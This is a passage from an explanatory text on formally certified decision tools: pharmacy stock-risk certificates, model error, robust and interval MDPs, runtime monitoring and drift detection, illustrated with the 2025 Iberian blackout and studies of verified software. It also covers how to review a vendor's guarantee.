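The model allows stock to run out only after it has been low, but if a regulator recalls the pharmacy's batch, a full stock can disappear in a day. The table assumes a 3% chance of this at each step that starts with full stock. Because the model gives such a jump a probability of zero, a single recall refutes it, whereas a wrong nonzero probability may take dozens of shortages to detect.

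A common cause missing from the model is much harder to detect. Suppose that 15 out of 16 shortages affect only a few hospitals, and 2% of express orders fail in them. The sixteenth is nationwide, so every hospital turns to the same suppliers and half the express orders fail. The average failure rate across shortages is 5%, exactly as in the model. Starting from full stock, the drug runs out in 1.3% of ordinary shortages and 25% of nationwide ones. The overall rate is 2.8%, below the 3.2% that the model predicts, so years of records would seem to confirm the certificate. If a nationwide shortage then hits 20 of the hospital's drugs at once, about five of them will run out, while the hospital would have expected fewer than one from the 4% limit for each drug.

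Sometimes the model is right and the data are wrong, perhaps because the stock record counts expired boxes. The table assumes that each time stock is low, there is a one in five chance that the record shows it as full. The tool then recommends carrying on, which in reality means waiting while stock is low. The damage is the same as if staff ignored one recommendation in five. Staff could find the error by doing a stocktake, but not by checking the proof.

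A guarantee also covers only a stated range of inputs. In the table, the pharmacist applies the policy to a second drug whose factory has burned down, so deliveries resume from full stock with probability 0.1 instead of 0.6. This is the easiest error to prevent, since the tool can refuse any drug the model was not built for. If the restriction appears only in the manual, a busy pharmacist may never see it.

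The table leaves out specifications that miss what people want, because the certified figure can still be correct. A tool that minimises the risk of running out of a drug will recommend sending every patient to another hospital if that action is available. Its proof will be valid, the pharmacy will never dispense the drug, and the stock data will match the model. Comparing predictions with observations can eventually reveal the other errors, but finding this one requires asking whether patients are getting what they need.

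Finally, following the advice can change the conditions that the model describes. One hospital's express orders barely affect a supplier. But if forty hospitals use the same tool and run low in the same week, forty orders may reach a supplier that can fill twenty. Half of the orders would then fail, so waiting, which carries a risk of 28.6%, would have been safer. Advice that is right for a hospital acting alone is therefore wrong when all forty follow it, and no hospital could have learned this from its own records. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example for self-driving cars. A million safe test miles are weak evidence about later years if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them.

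### Why optimising makes errors worse

An optimiser picks the plan that looks best in the model. A plan can look best because it is good or because the model underestimates its cost, and the search selects for both equally.

Suppose a tool compares 100 plans that would each cost 100. Its estimates are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 10. The lowest of the 100 estimates is typically about 2.5 standard deviations too low, so the best-looking plan appears to cost about 75 but actually costs 100. Decision analysts call this the *optimiser's curse*. The underestimate grows with the number of plans compared. The best-looking plan appears to cost about 85 when there are ten plans and about 68 when there are a thousand.

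The curse can also lead to a worse choice. Suppose the hospital also has a familiar plan that it knows will cost exactly 80, much less than any of the other 100 would actually cost. About nine times in ten, at least one of the other plans' estimates falls below 80, and the tool recommends the plan with the lowest estimate instead. A certificate would correctly prove that no plan has a lower cost in the model than the recommended one.

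The same thing can happen to the numbers that go into a model. Suppose five suppliers offer express orders, each fails on 10% of them, and the pharmacy has records of 20 past orders with each. On average, the supplier with the best record will have failed on only about 3% of its orders. A model that uses this figure gives a risk of about 2% from full stock, but the true risk is just over 6%. Each record is an unbiased estimate on its own, but choosing a supplier by its record and then using the same record to predict its performance introduces a bias.

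Optimal plans also tend to leave no slack. In the earlier example with two medicines, the best plan used all the room, all six hours of the technician's time and all the ingredients for the first medicine. If a batch of the second medicine takes ten minutes longer than the model assumes, the technician cannot finish. A planner working by hand might have left half an hour free out of habit, but an optimiser removes such slack unless the specification requires it.

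### Bugs around verified software

Software is the best case for a proof about a model, because the model can be the program itself. Even so, errors can get in at the boundary of what the proof covers. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. A distributed system is a set of programs on several computers that have to work together even when messages go missing or a machine stops. Testing and reading the code revealed 16 bugs, many of them serious, including some that crashed servers.

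The proofs themselves held up. Faria (2017), writing in a discussion among safety engineers (*Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*), quotes the paper's finding that the bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools, and the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified part to the rest of the computer. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and found none.

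MIT CSAIL's lecture notes, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, explain that a specification may guarantee too little or too much. Their example is whether the system carries out each request at most once. If a pharmacy's ordering software were proved to meet a specification without that guarantee, it could order a drug twice after a repeated network message, and the proof would still hold. The notes also mention wrong assumptions about unverified parts, such as the operating system that sends the messages.

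Fonseca and colleagues contrast the verified systems, in which they found no protocol bugs, with unverified distributed systems, which had recorded protocol bugs. Jones (2017), replying in the same discussion, objects that the useful question is which technique produces the most reliable software for a given amount of money and effort, and that a team that had spent as much on testing might have done equally well. The study's evidence is not enough to settle that, but it does support the narrower conclusion that the proofs left few or no errors in what they covered and that the remaining errors were concentrated where the proofs stopped.

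This boundary is much longer for a planning tool, because it includes the program that reads the stock record, the program that sends the order, and every assumption in the model about suppliers and patients. An operating system's interface can be tested against its documentation, but there is no such documentation for how a supplier behaves.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025 the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had checked the day's plan against a model and a set of security criteria, though no formal certificate was involved. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Red Eléctrica (2026) reports that, according to the panel's final report, all the operator's analyses had shown that the system met every security criterion in the regulations.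 The company has an obvious interest in stressing this, but if it is right, the grid failed even though the plan had passed its checks.

One criterion, N-1, is that the grid must survive the failure of any single component. Voltage needs separate planning. It depends on *reactive power*, which moves back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines tend to raise the voltage, and power stations can lower it by absorbing reactive power. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) explains that the operator calculates each day how many conventional power stations must run to control voltage, based on expected demand, trade with other countries and the stations available. In a summary of its findings, Red Eléctrica (2025) says it made these calculations "always assuming" that all stations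 met their legal obligations.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found that some conventional stations missed a requirement to match their reactive power targets at least 75% of the time, and that missing it had no financial consequences. Wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less whenever they produced less, even if the voltage was rising.

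Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reconstructs the sequence from the final report. Shortly after noon, power twice swung back and forth across the grid. Spanish and French operators damped the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also pushed the voltage up. From 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts and absorbed less reactive power. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, and the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation. Each disconnection raised the voltage further and triggered others, and the collapse was complete 27 seconds after the transformer disconnected.

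The automatic defences worked as designed, but their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation, when the right response is to disconnect customers. Here the voltage was already too high, and disconnecting customers raises it further.

Red Eléctrica argues that the security criteria cover one failure and that at least nine generating plants wrongly disconnected. This fairly describes what the rules required, but counting the disconnections as nine separate failures makes the event seem less predictable than it was. Nine independent failures, each with a probability of one in a thousand, would have a combined probability of 10⁻²⁷, but here each disconnection made the next more likely. An analysis that tests one failure at a time can reveal such a chain only if the model includes whatever makes the next plant disconnect. Some of that information was missing or wrong. According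 to ENTSO-E's panel, many plants had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs, and Power Magazine reports that grid operators could not monitor or control most small rooftop solar systems.

The voltage limits also missed part of the danger. When the transformer near Granada disconnected, the voltage on the transmission grid was below 418 kilovolts, under the Spanish limit of 435, but the voltage on the plant's side of the transformer was probably too high. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by an American research institute, suggests that the cause was how fast the voltage rose. In some places it rose by more than 15 kilovolts in 30 seconds, while the equipment that adjusts such transformers typically waits 10 to 60 seconds before it first acts. A plan can keep the voltage within its limits at every moment and still let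 it change too fast. The limit also left little margin, since some plants only had to stay connected up to 435 kilovolts.

The plan's inputs had changed as well. Strategic Energy, reporting on the Spanish government's investigation, says that the operator had scheduled ten power stations to control the voltage. One became unavailable the day before, and the operator did not replace it. According to EPRI, this left the lowest number of such stations of any day in 2025 up to then. EPRI also notes that the investigation reports it reviewed do not specify which network layout and power stations the operator had studied the day before. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the calculation was wrong or was right for a situation that no longer existed by noon.

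Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish utilities that paid for EPRI's review, are parties to the dispute over blame. Their industry group said that its members had followed the rules and that the operator had chosen to run too few stations, according to Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025). The operator replied that the utilities had not absorbed the reactive power they were supposed to, and both claims can be true. The panel did not assign blame and found no single cause, but UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion that the key phenomenon was ineffective voltage control. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

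On 22 April, six days earlier, the voltage in the south-west of Spain rose by around 20 kilovolts in less than two minutes, exceeded 440 kilovolts in places and caused some facilities to disconnect. EPRI found no comprehensive public report on that event. The grid had already left the range that the plans relied on, without any fault to explain it, which was evidence that at least one of the plans' assumptions was wrong.

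### Is a guarantee about a model worth having?

Even a valid formal proof that Spain's plan met the N-1 criterion would not have prevented the blackout. Sceptics see this as a general problem, because proofs apply to symbols and nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for a power grid, let alone a human body. Engineers used formal verification on a computer that helped NASA's Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021, but they proved properties of the computer's design, not that the rover would land safely. Even a perfect model needs accurate data about the starting situation, which may be harder to get than the model. Somebody also has to establish that the machine or hospital is the one the proof describes.

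In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds's main objection is complexity. Some proposals for safe AI would require models of how molecules affect people, and Hatfield-Dodds compares this requirement to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds is more favourable towards using AI to write verified software, but does not accept it as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

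Another objection is that the word "guarantee" may lead a pharmacist to trust the pharmacy's 4% limit more than the data justify. The limit is a theorem about a model that contains the numbers 0.4 and 0.05. Both numbers are estimates, so the limit is also an estimate when applied to the hospital. Engineers who calculate how often a bridge or a drone will fail call their result an estimate.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the alternatives are weaker. Testing can miss serious failures. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Testing also relies on new situations resembling the tested ones, and more powerful AI systems will create more situations without precedent. A model written before such a situation arises may be just as outdated as a test, but if its assumptions are explicit, someone can notice which of them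 has failed.

They also point to the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for mathematical models but not for certificates, because bridges became safe through approximate models and generous margins, without machine-checked proofs about the finished structure.

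A stronger reply is that a model can be cautious instead of exact, an idea Dalrymple and colleagues build into their definition. If the pharmacy's model assumes that 10% of express orders fail and the true rate is 5%, the guarantee still holds. This works well when everyone knows which direction is cautious. In Spain, disconnecting customers was the cautious response to a shortage of generation but the wrong response to high voltage. Cutting exports calmed the swings but left less room for voltage to rise. Someone who has overlooked a mechanism can't know which assumptions are cautious with respect to it.

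AI has changed part of this dispute by making proofs easier to produce. Sceptics expected it to help with proofs sooner than with models and specifications, and the record of language models so far supports that view. Easier proofs make certified tools more practical, but they don't make the tools' models more accurate.

Zou (2026) argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that better prediction would not be enough either. A program can learn from data that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but to justify a safety claim, engineers also need to know what happens to this particular vehicle when visibility gets worse or a sensor degrades. That requires a causal model with stated assumptions and limits. The forty hospitals had the same problem, since their records predicted the supplier's behaviour well until the tool changed how many of them placed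 orders.

Much of the disagreement arises because people have different tasks in mind. The sceptics' best examples involve biology or human society, where nobody knows how to write an adequate model. For the five deliveries, the model is a table of clearances that a pharmacist can read in a minute. For such a task, the realistic alternative to a certified plan is usually an uncertified plan from the same model, which has the same model errors and possibly software bugs too. If bugs spoiled 1% of recommendations and model errors spoiled another 5%, perfect certificates would reduce the total from about 6% to 5%. This gain is small, but it would be larger for tasks where the model is simple and the search is hard.

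Certificates also make failures easier to investigate. Suppose the drug runs out in three of the first ten shortages that start with full stock, despite a valid certificate for a 4% risk. If the model were right, the chance of three or more failures would be less than 1%. Staff can check the stock record, the suppliers' failure rates and whether anyone placed the orders, without having to examine the planning software.

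## Allowing for model error and detecting it in use

A builder can prepare for model error in two ways. Before deployment, the builder can prove the guarantee for a whole range of models, so that it still holds if the numbers are slightly wrong. Once the tool is in use, a runtime monitor can compare events with the model and warn staff when they don't match. The range protects only against errors that somebody thought to include, and monitoring can take a long time to reveal a change.

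### Plans that work for a range of values

*Robust optimisation* looks for the best plan that satisfies the constraints for every value in an uncertainty set. The earlier plan made three batches of the first medicine and one of the second, which treated 11 patients and used all six hours of the technician's time. Suppose a batch of the second medicine can take anything from three hours to three hours and 20 minutes. The longest time is the hardest to fit in, so the tool replaces *x* + 3*y* ≤ 6 with *x* + 3⅓*y* ≤ 6. The best plan is now three batches of the first medicine and 0.9 of the second, enough for 10.8 patients. The multipliers 0, 0.6 and 2.4 prove that no plan does better, and the checker works as before.

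The loss of 0.2 patients is the *price of robustness*. If the pharmacy can make only whole batches, the best robust plan drops the second medicine and treats 9 patients, so the same 20 minutes of uncertainty causes a loss ten times as large. *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization* (2026), a tutorial on humanitarian logistics, finds a similar contrast in transport networks, where the loss from avoiding a bottleneck is small if there are good alternative routes but large if the only alternative is a long detour. The tutorial therefore recommends always calculating the price of robustness.

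### One certificate for many models

In an *interval MDP*, each probability has a lower and an upper limit instead of a single value. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe this planning as a game against "nature", an imaginary opponent who picks the probabilities within those limits. The certificate still assigns a number to each state, but the average number after one step must now be no larger than the state's own number even under the worst probabilities nature could pick.

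The checker can easily find the worst probabilities by giving every outcome its lowest probability, then handing out the remainder, starting with the outcome that has the highest number. Suppose that each probability for waiting while stock is low could be off by 0.1. The lowest values are 0.4 for "resupplied", 0.2 for "low" and 0.1 for "out", which leaves 0.3 to hand out. The checker gives 0.2 to "out", which brings it to its upper limit, and the last 0.1 to "low". In the worst case, "out" and "low" each have probability 0.3, and the risk for a pharmacist who always waits is 0.3/0.7, or 42.9%, instead of 28.6%.

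Numbers that pass this test form an ordinary certificate for every model in the set. The test applies to each step separately, so the guarantee holds even if the probabilities keep changing within their limits.

Builders may not need a new checker. If the policy is fixed, they can treat nature's extreme choices as extra actions and certify a limit that holds whichever action occurs. The verified checker from Chatterjee and colleagues already handles such limits. However, a state with many possible outcomes can have a very large number of extreme choices.

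All this assumes that the probabilities for each state and action can vary independently. The worst case may then combine values that never occur together, for example if express orders fail mostly in August, when the wards are quiet and stock lasts longer. The certificate is still valid but more cautious than necessary. Suilen and colleagues report that computing a policy's worst case is NP-hard in general when the set includes dependencies between these probabilities, which means that no known method is fast on all large problems.

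A short list of complete models is often a good compromise. The pharmacy could have one model for ordinary shortages and another for nationwide ones. A separate certificate for each would show the 25% risk from full stock in nationwide shortages, which the overall average hides. Finding the best policy for such a list is harder than checking a given policy, because the best action can depend on everything that has happened so far.

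### How much data a guarantee needs

The limits have to come from somewhere, usually from records. Suppose the pharmacy has observed *n* steps that started with full stock, and stock ran low after 40% of them. It has also placed *n* express orders, of which 5% failed. Hoeffding's inequality, which *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) uses for similar intervals, gives a margin of error for each figure:

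margin = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2*n*)

With 95% confidence, the true probability is within 0.136 of the observed frequency for 100 observations, and within 0.043 for 1,000. Each interval is wrong at most 5% of the time, so both are right together at least 90% of the time.

With 1,000 observations of each kind, stock runs low with probability at most 0.443, and an express order fails with probability at most 0.093. The tool can then certify limits of 0.07 for "full" and 0.157 for "low":

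| State | Claimed limit | Worst average after one step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.07 | 0.557 × 0 + 0.443 × 0.157 = 0.0696 | Pass |
| Low | 0.157 | 0.907 × 0.07 + 0.093 × 1 = 0.1565 | Pass |

The original limits of 0.04 and 0.09 fail, because the worst average from "low" would be about 0.129.

Hoeffding's inequality works for any quantity between fixed limits, so it gives wider intervals than necessary for yes-or-no events. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) notes that intervals designed for these events, such as the Wilson interval, are much tighter. The table shows the lowest risk that the pharmacy could certify with each method. The Wilson interval is approximate, so its confidence level is slightly less reliable.

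| Observations of each kind | Full, Hoeffding | Low, Hoeffding | Full, Wilson | Low, Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.7% | 33.0% | 10.7% | 21.3% |
| 1,000 | 6.9% | 15.5% | 4.8% | 11.0% |
| 10,000 | 4.3% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 8.9% |

If the two probabilities were exactly right, the risks would be 3.2% and 8.1%. The pharmacy's first guarantee was a risk of at most 10% from either state. To support it with data, the pharmacy would need about 14,000 observations of each kind using Hoeffding's inequality, or about 2,100 using Wilson intervals.

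A shortage that starts with full stock leads to about 0.65 express orders on average, so a hospital with 50 such shortages a year would need about 31 years to observe 1,000 orders. Forty hospitals could pool their records and reach that number in under ten months, but they would have to be similar enough to share one model. The inequality also requires independent observations. If 200 of the orders went to the same overloaded supplier in the same week, they would count as far fewer than 200 independent observations.

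Larger models need more data for each probability and have more probabilities to estimate. With 1,000 unknown probabilities, each interval needs 99.99% confidence to keep the joint confidence at 90%, which takes about 2.7 times as many observations per probability. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) reduces the data needed by estimating the parts of a model separately. Developers modeling two drugs could then estimate how each drug's stock behaves without data on every combination of stock levels.

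### Sets of probability distributions

The uncertainty set can contain probability distributions when an uncertain quantity, such as the length of an operation, can take any value in a range. One option is to include every distribution with a given average and standard deviation. *A Robust Chance Constrained Approach to Surgery Scheduling* (Caserta, García Romero and Vaquero, 2026) uses Cantelli's inequality for this. To keep the chance of an overrun at or below α, the schedule must allow the average duration plus √((1 − α)/α) standard deviations. Suppose an operation lasts two hours on average, with a standard deviation of 24 minutes. A 5% limit then requires 105 extra minutes if the distribution's shape is unknown, but only 39 if the hospital knows that it is normal.

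Adding that time selectively helps. Caserta and colleagues let the scheduling program set a separate overrun limit, between 0.5% and 10%, for each operation. They tested this on ten periods from the 2018 records of a hospital in Madrid, planning with earlier data and then simulating each schedule with the actual durations. Compared with schedules based on average durations, the number of operations that started more than 90 minutes late fell from 3.0 to 0.1 per period, and overtime fell from 597 to 347 minutes. Adding a flat 50% to every duration gave longer worst delays than adding 30%, because the larger blocks were harder to fit and left some rooms with long chains of operations.

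Another kind of set contains every distribution within a certain *Wasserstein distance* of the one seen in past data. This distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. A larger distance protects against bigger departures from the past data.

### When more caution makes things worse

A wide enough range makes almost any guarantee true, but may also make it useless. With 100 observations and Hoeffding's inequality, the pharmacy can certify only that the risk of ordering when stock is low is at most 33%. If it knows the probabilities for waiting exactly, the risk of waiting is 28.6%. A tool that minimises the worst case would then recommend waiting, even though the best estimate of the risk of ordering is 8.1%. Worst-case planning favours familiar actions, which offsets the optimiser's tendency to pick plans whose risks it has underestimated.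 But it can also stop a hospital from ever collecting the data that would show an unfamiliar action to be better.

Too much caution can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. In *Distributionally Robust Scheduling of Electrified Heating Under Heat Demand Forecast Uncertainty*, Quattrociocchi, Talukdar and colleagues (2026) planned electricity purchases for a Danish boiler with a heat storage tank, using Wasserstein sets of various radii. In their simulation of January to March 2025, a radius of 0.05 reduced unmet heat demand by about 40% compared with a schedule based on the forecast alone, and the total cost was close to its minimum. Beyond that radius, the cost rose steeply because the planned purchases overfilled the tank. The researchers found the best radius by comparing results over the simulated days, but an operator has to choose it in advance.

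No interval covers a mechanism the model leaves out. In an interval MDP as Suilen and colleagues define it, a step the model treats as impossible has lower and upper probability limits of zero, so it stays impossible in every model in the set. The pharmacy's model has no step from "full" to "out". With the recalls described earlier, the true risk from full stock is 7.8%, which exceeds the 7% limit certified with 1,000 observations and stays below the 17.7% limit only by luck.

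A builder can allow for unforeseen events by adding a catch-all step from every state to "out". If none has occurred in 1,000 steps, a standard calculation puts an upper limit of about 0.3% on the probability of the catch-all step. Using that limit would raise the risk of reaching "out" from full stock from 3.2% to about 3.9%. But this assumes that unforeseen events stay as rare as they have been so far, so it would not cover a change such as forty hospitals adopting the same tool next year.

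### The cost of caution in a wind power study

In *Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations*, Stratigakos, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of robustness and its results on held-out data. Their program schedules power stations 15 minutes ahead, along with reserves in case the wind forecast is wrong. They used about 5,000 observations to build the forecasts, 1,500 to set the size of the uncertainty sets and 4,400 later ones to test the schedules. The larger of their two test grids has 73 conventional generators, 120 lines and four wind farms.

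They compared two ways of choosing the set's size. The usual way makes the set large enough to contain the actual wind output with a target probability. But a schedule can also meet its constraints for many outcomes outside the set, so the researchers instead made the set just large enough for the schedule to meet them with that probability. The table shows results on the larger grid for one of the shapes they tried, with the cost for each 15-minute period.

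| Target | Constraints met, new method | Cost | Constraints met, usual method | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80.3% | $41,250 | 91.4% | $43,320 |
| 80% | 85.8% | $42,010 | 94.4% | $44,480 |
| 90% | 93.2% | $43,800 | 97.1% | $46,090 |
| 95% | 96.2% | $45,350 | 98.5% | $47,940 |

With the new method, raising the target from 70% to 95% increased the cost by about 10% on the larger grid and less than 3% on the smaller one. Across all shapes and targets, the usual method cost about 5% more than the new one on the larger grid and 0.7% more on the smaller one.

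Most of this saving comes from meeting the constraints less often. With a target of only 75%, the usual method met them 93.3% of the time at a cost of $43,830, almost exactly the same reliability and cost as the new method with a target of 90%. The new method's main advantage is that the reliability operators get is closer to the target they set.

Another shape was cheaper still but narrowly missed its two highest targets, reaching 89.9% instead of 90% and 94.4% instead of 95%. The guarantee assumes that later data resemble the data used to set the size, and the researchers recommend resetting the size periodically. Their grid model, a standard simplification, also leaves out voltage and reactive power, so no uncertainty set for wind would have protected such a schedule against the chain of events in Spain.

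### Deriving what to watch from the proof

The assumptions behind a proof can also determine what a monitor should watch. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for deriving monitors from models of hybrid systems, such as the warming vaccine container.

Engineers first prove that every run of the model stays safe if it starts in a permitted state. ModelPlex then turns the question "could the model have moved from this state to that one?" into a formula about the values before and after a step, and proves the formula correct. While the system runs, the monitor inserts actual measurements into the formula. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that this completes the proof for the two observed states. If the formula is true, the model allows the observed step, so the new state is safe too.

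*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives a small example with a car at position *p* whose controller sets a new velocity *v*⁺ at least every *T* seconds. The main part of the monitor's formula is *p* + *Tv*⁺ > 0, which means the car cannot reach position 0 before the next decision. Suppose the car is 10 metres from position 0 and the controller decides every half second. Driving towards 0 at 15 metres per second passes the check, because the car would still be 2.5 metres away after half a second, but driving at 25 metres per second fails. The monitor needs only the controller's output, so the controller can be a neural network that nobody has verified.

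A monitor can also check the physical part of a model. Under the assumptions of the earlier proof, the vaccine container should warm from 5°C to at most about 6.0°C in 30 minutes. If the sensor shows 6.8°C then, the container is still below its 8°C limit, but the proof no longer applies. At that rate of warming, the driver has about 22 minutes before the vaccine gets too warm.

A monitor can reject a controller's decision before it takes effect, but can detect a wrong physical assumption only from its consequences. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) shows that its monitor detects violations of such assumptions at the earliest possible moment. Even so, the proof would cover a recovery only if the fallback had taken over when the violation began.

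For the pharmacy, the equivalent monitor is a list of the steps that the model allows. From "full", stock can run low or deliveries can resume. If a recall empties the shelves overnight, that one event is enough to show that the model is wrong, though the warning comes too late for that drug.

Some guarantees, such as a limit on harm in individual cases, are impossible to monitor because nobody sees the outcome of the action not taken. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds that a monitor is only as reliable as the step that translates raw measurements into the terms of the model. If the stock record counts expired boxes, a monitor that reads the same record will not detect the error.

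### Detecting drift

A single event cannot show that a probability has risen from 0.4 to 0.55, so the monitor has to accumulate evidence. Sequential tests let staff check that evidence after every shortage without raising the overall chance of a false alarm, as repeating an ordinary statistical test would.

One such test keeps a score that starts at 1. After each step that begins with full stock, the monitor multiplies the score by 0.55/0.4 = 1.375 if stock has run low, or by 0.45/0.6 = 0.75 if deliveries have resumed. It raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. If the true probability is still 0.4, the average factor is 0.4 × 1.375 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. By the same argument that limits the risk in the pharmacy's certificate, the chance of a false alarm is then at most 1/20, or 5%, however long the monitor runs.

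If the probability has risen to 0.55, the logarithm of the score grows by about 0.0457 per observation. It has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 66 observations from about 32 shortages. A hospital with 50 shortages a year would need seven to eight months to collect this data. During this time the risk from full stock is about 5.8%, above the 4% limit in the original certificate.

Changes in the rate of rare events take even longer to detect. If the failure rate of express orders doubles from 5% to 10%, a similar test needs about 145 orders, which would take more than four years to accumulate. Large changes are much easier to detect. A test designed for a failure rate of 50% multiplies its score by 10 after each failed order, so two failures in a row set off the alarm.

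The simple score can be slow to detect a change that comes late. The score tends to shrink while the model is right, so after 200 observations without a change it would typically need about 200 more to get back to 1. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new score at every observation and adding the scores together. The guarantee then concerns how often false alarms occur. With an alarm level of 1,000, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 observations.

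A better test would not remove the delay. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) develops detectors for several problems, including detecting a change in the probabilities of a two-state process. It proves that, under certain conditions, their detection delay is close to the shortest any method could achieve at a very low rate of false alarms.

Drift tests also have to account for the uncertainty set. If the guarantee already allows for probabilities up to 0.443, the monitor should raise an alarm only when the true value is probably higher than that. Detecting a rise to 0.55 then takes about 130 observations instead of 66. A wider range makes the guarantee less likely to fail, but a failure takes longer to detect.

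### After an alarm

As Zou points out, a system has to both detect a change and work out what it means for safety. The right response depends on which assumption has failed.

| What the monitor detects | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Stock runs low more often than the range allows | A wrong number | Withdraw the guarantee and certify a wider range |
| Several express orders fail in a row | Overloaded suppliers | Switch to a plan that does not need them |
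| The stock record and a stocktake disagree | Bad data | Stop giving advice until someone corrects the record |
| Full stock disappears in one step | A missing mechanism | Withdraw the guarantee and hand over to the pharmacist |

A tool can sometimes keep its advice after withdrawing the guarantee. If stock runs low with probability 0.55 instead of 0.4, the old limits are false, but an express order is still better than waiting, and stays better up to a probability of about 0.87. The tool can keep recommending the express order without a certificate while it prepares a new one. For a range up to 0.6, it could certify limits of 7% from full stock and 12% from low stock. The new range must come from data, not from widening the old one just enough to silence the alarm.

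*Falling back to a simple plan* works only if the plan does not depend on the assumption that has just failed. When suppliers are overloaded, another express order is a poor fallback. The pharmacy could instead restrict the drug to urgent cases, provided it acts while there is still stock to ration and the hospital has agreed in advance which cases count as urgent. In automatic control, a verified backup controller can take over. According to *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), users typically write such fallbacks for each application, but a logic solver can also find one by searching for an action that the monitor would accept. Platzer's *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes research on controllers that steer back towards well-modelled conditions after leaving them.

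*Handing over to a person* makes sense when nobody knows what has gone wrong and there is time to find out. The pharmacist needs to know which observation contradicted the model, which recommendations relied on the failed assumption and how long the stock will last. The message "guarantee unavailable" alone would not help them investigate. Staff would also learn to ignore real alarms if false ones were frequent, so the hospital should set the alarm level by weighing the burden of an unnecessary investigation against the harm of a late warning.

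Somebody then has to repair the model and prove the guarantee again. For the pharmacy, a new certificate takes a fraction of a second once the numbers are right, but proofs about physical systems can take much more work. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026), which deals with open-source software for self-driving cars, reports that existing proofs had to be redone from scratch because newer versions of the proof tool no longer supported some of the steps. A hospital or manufacturer that relies on such proofs needs people who can still update them years later.

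## Judging whether a certified tool can be relied on

A vendor offers the hospital a tool built on the four-state pharmacy model. The tool recommends an express order whenever stock is low, and the vendor promises "mathematically guaranteed drug availability" in its brochure. Before staff rely on the tool, someone who neither built it nor sells it should review it. The reviewer needs to get the exact claim, rerun the checker, confirm that the certificate matches the recommendation, test the model on new data, find out who approved the specification, and ask what happens when there is an alarm. The order matters because testing a model is of little use until the reviewer knows that the certificate is about that model.

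### Getting the exact claim

The reviewer first asks for the guarantee in one sentence, the complete model and a list of assumptions. With the limits that 1,000 observations of each kind supported, a good answer would be:

*If full stock runs low with probability at most 44.3% at each step, express orders fail with probability at most 9.3%, the stock record is right, and staff place an express order every time stock is low, then the drug runs out in at most 7% of shortages that start with full stock and 15.7% of those that start with low stock.*

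The brochure's phrase is a bad answer because it gives no probability or conditions. "The plan is optimal" does not address risk. An accuracy figure is no better if the vendor can't explain what it is a percentage of.

The vendor should justify the assumptions as well as list them. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny and colleagues, 2010) described a draft of DO-333, the aviation industry's guidance on mathematical proofs about software. The draft required developers to describe and justify every assumption behind an analysis. For the pharmacy, that means providing the order records that support the 9.3% figure. If a language model wrote any part of the tool's model, the reviewer should also ask how the vendor checked the translation and how often such translations were wrong.

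### Rerunning the check and matching it to the recommendation

The reviewer should get the checker from somewhere other than the vendor and run it on the hospital's own computer. The pharmacy's certificate is small enough to check with a calculator. The reviewer can easily test any checker by spoiling a certificate on purpose. For example, if the reviewer changes the limit for full stock from 0.07 to 0.06, the checker has to reject the certificate, because the worst average after one step is about 0.07.

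A checker that passes this test can still have bugs, so it is better to use a formally verified one or to add a second one written by different people. Similarly, Pothon, who writes about software tools for avionics, notes that the aviation industry's guidance gives the use of dissimilar tools as an example of an alternative to the usual approval of a single tool.

Neither a green tick on the vendor's screen nor a checker that runs only on the vendor's server is enough evidence that a tool can be relied on. If the checker rejects a certificate, the vendor may be right to blame rounding, but should then supply a certificate that passes.

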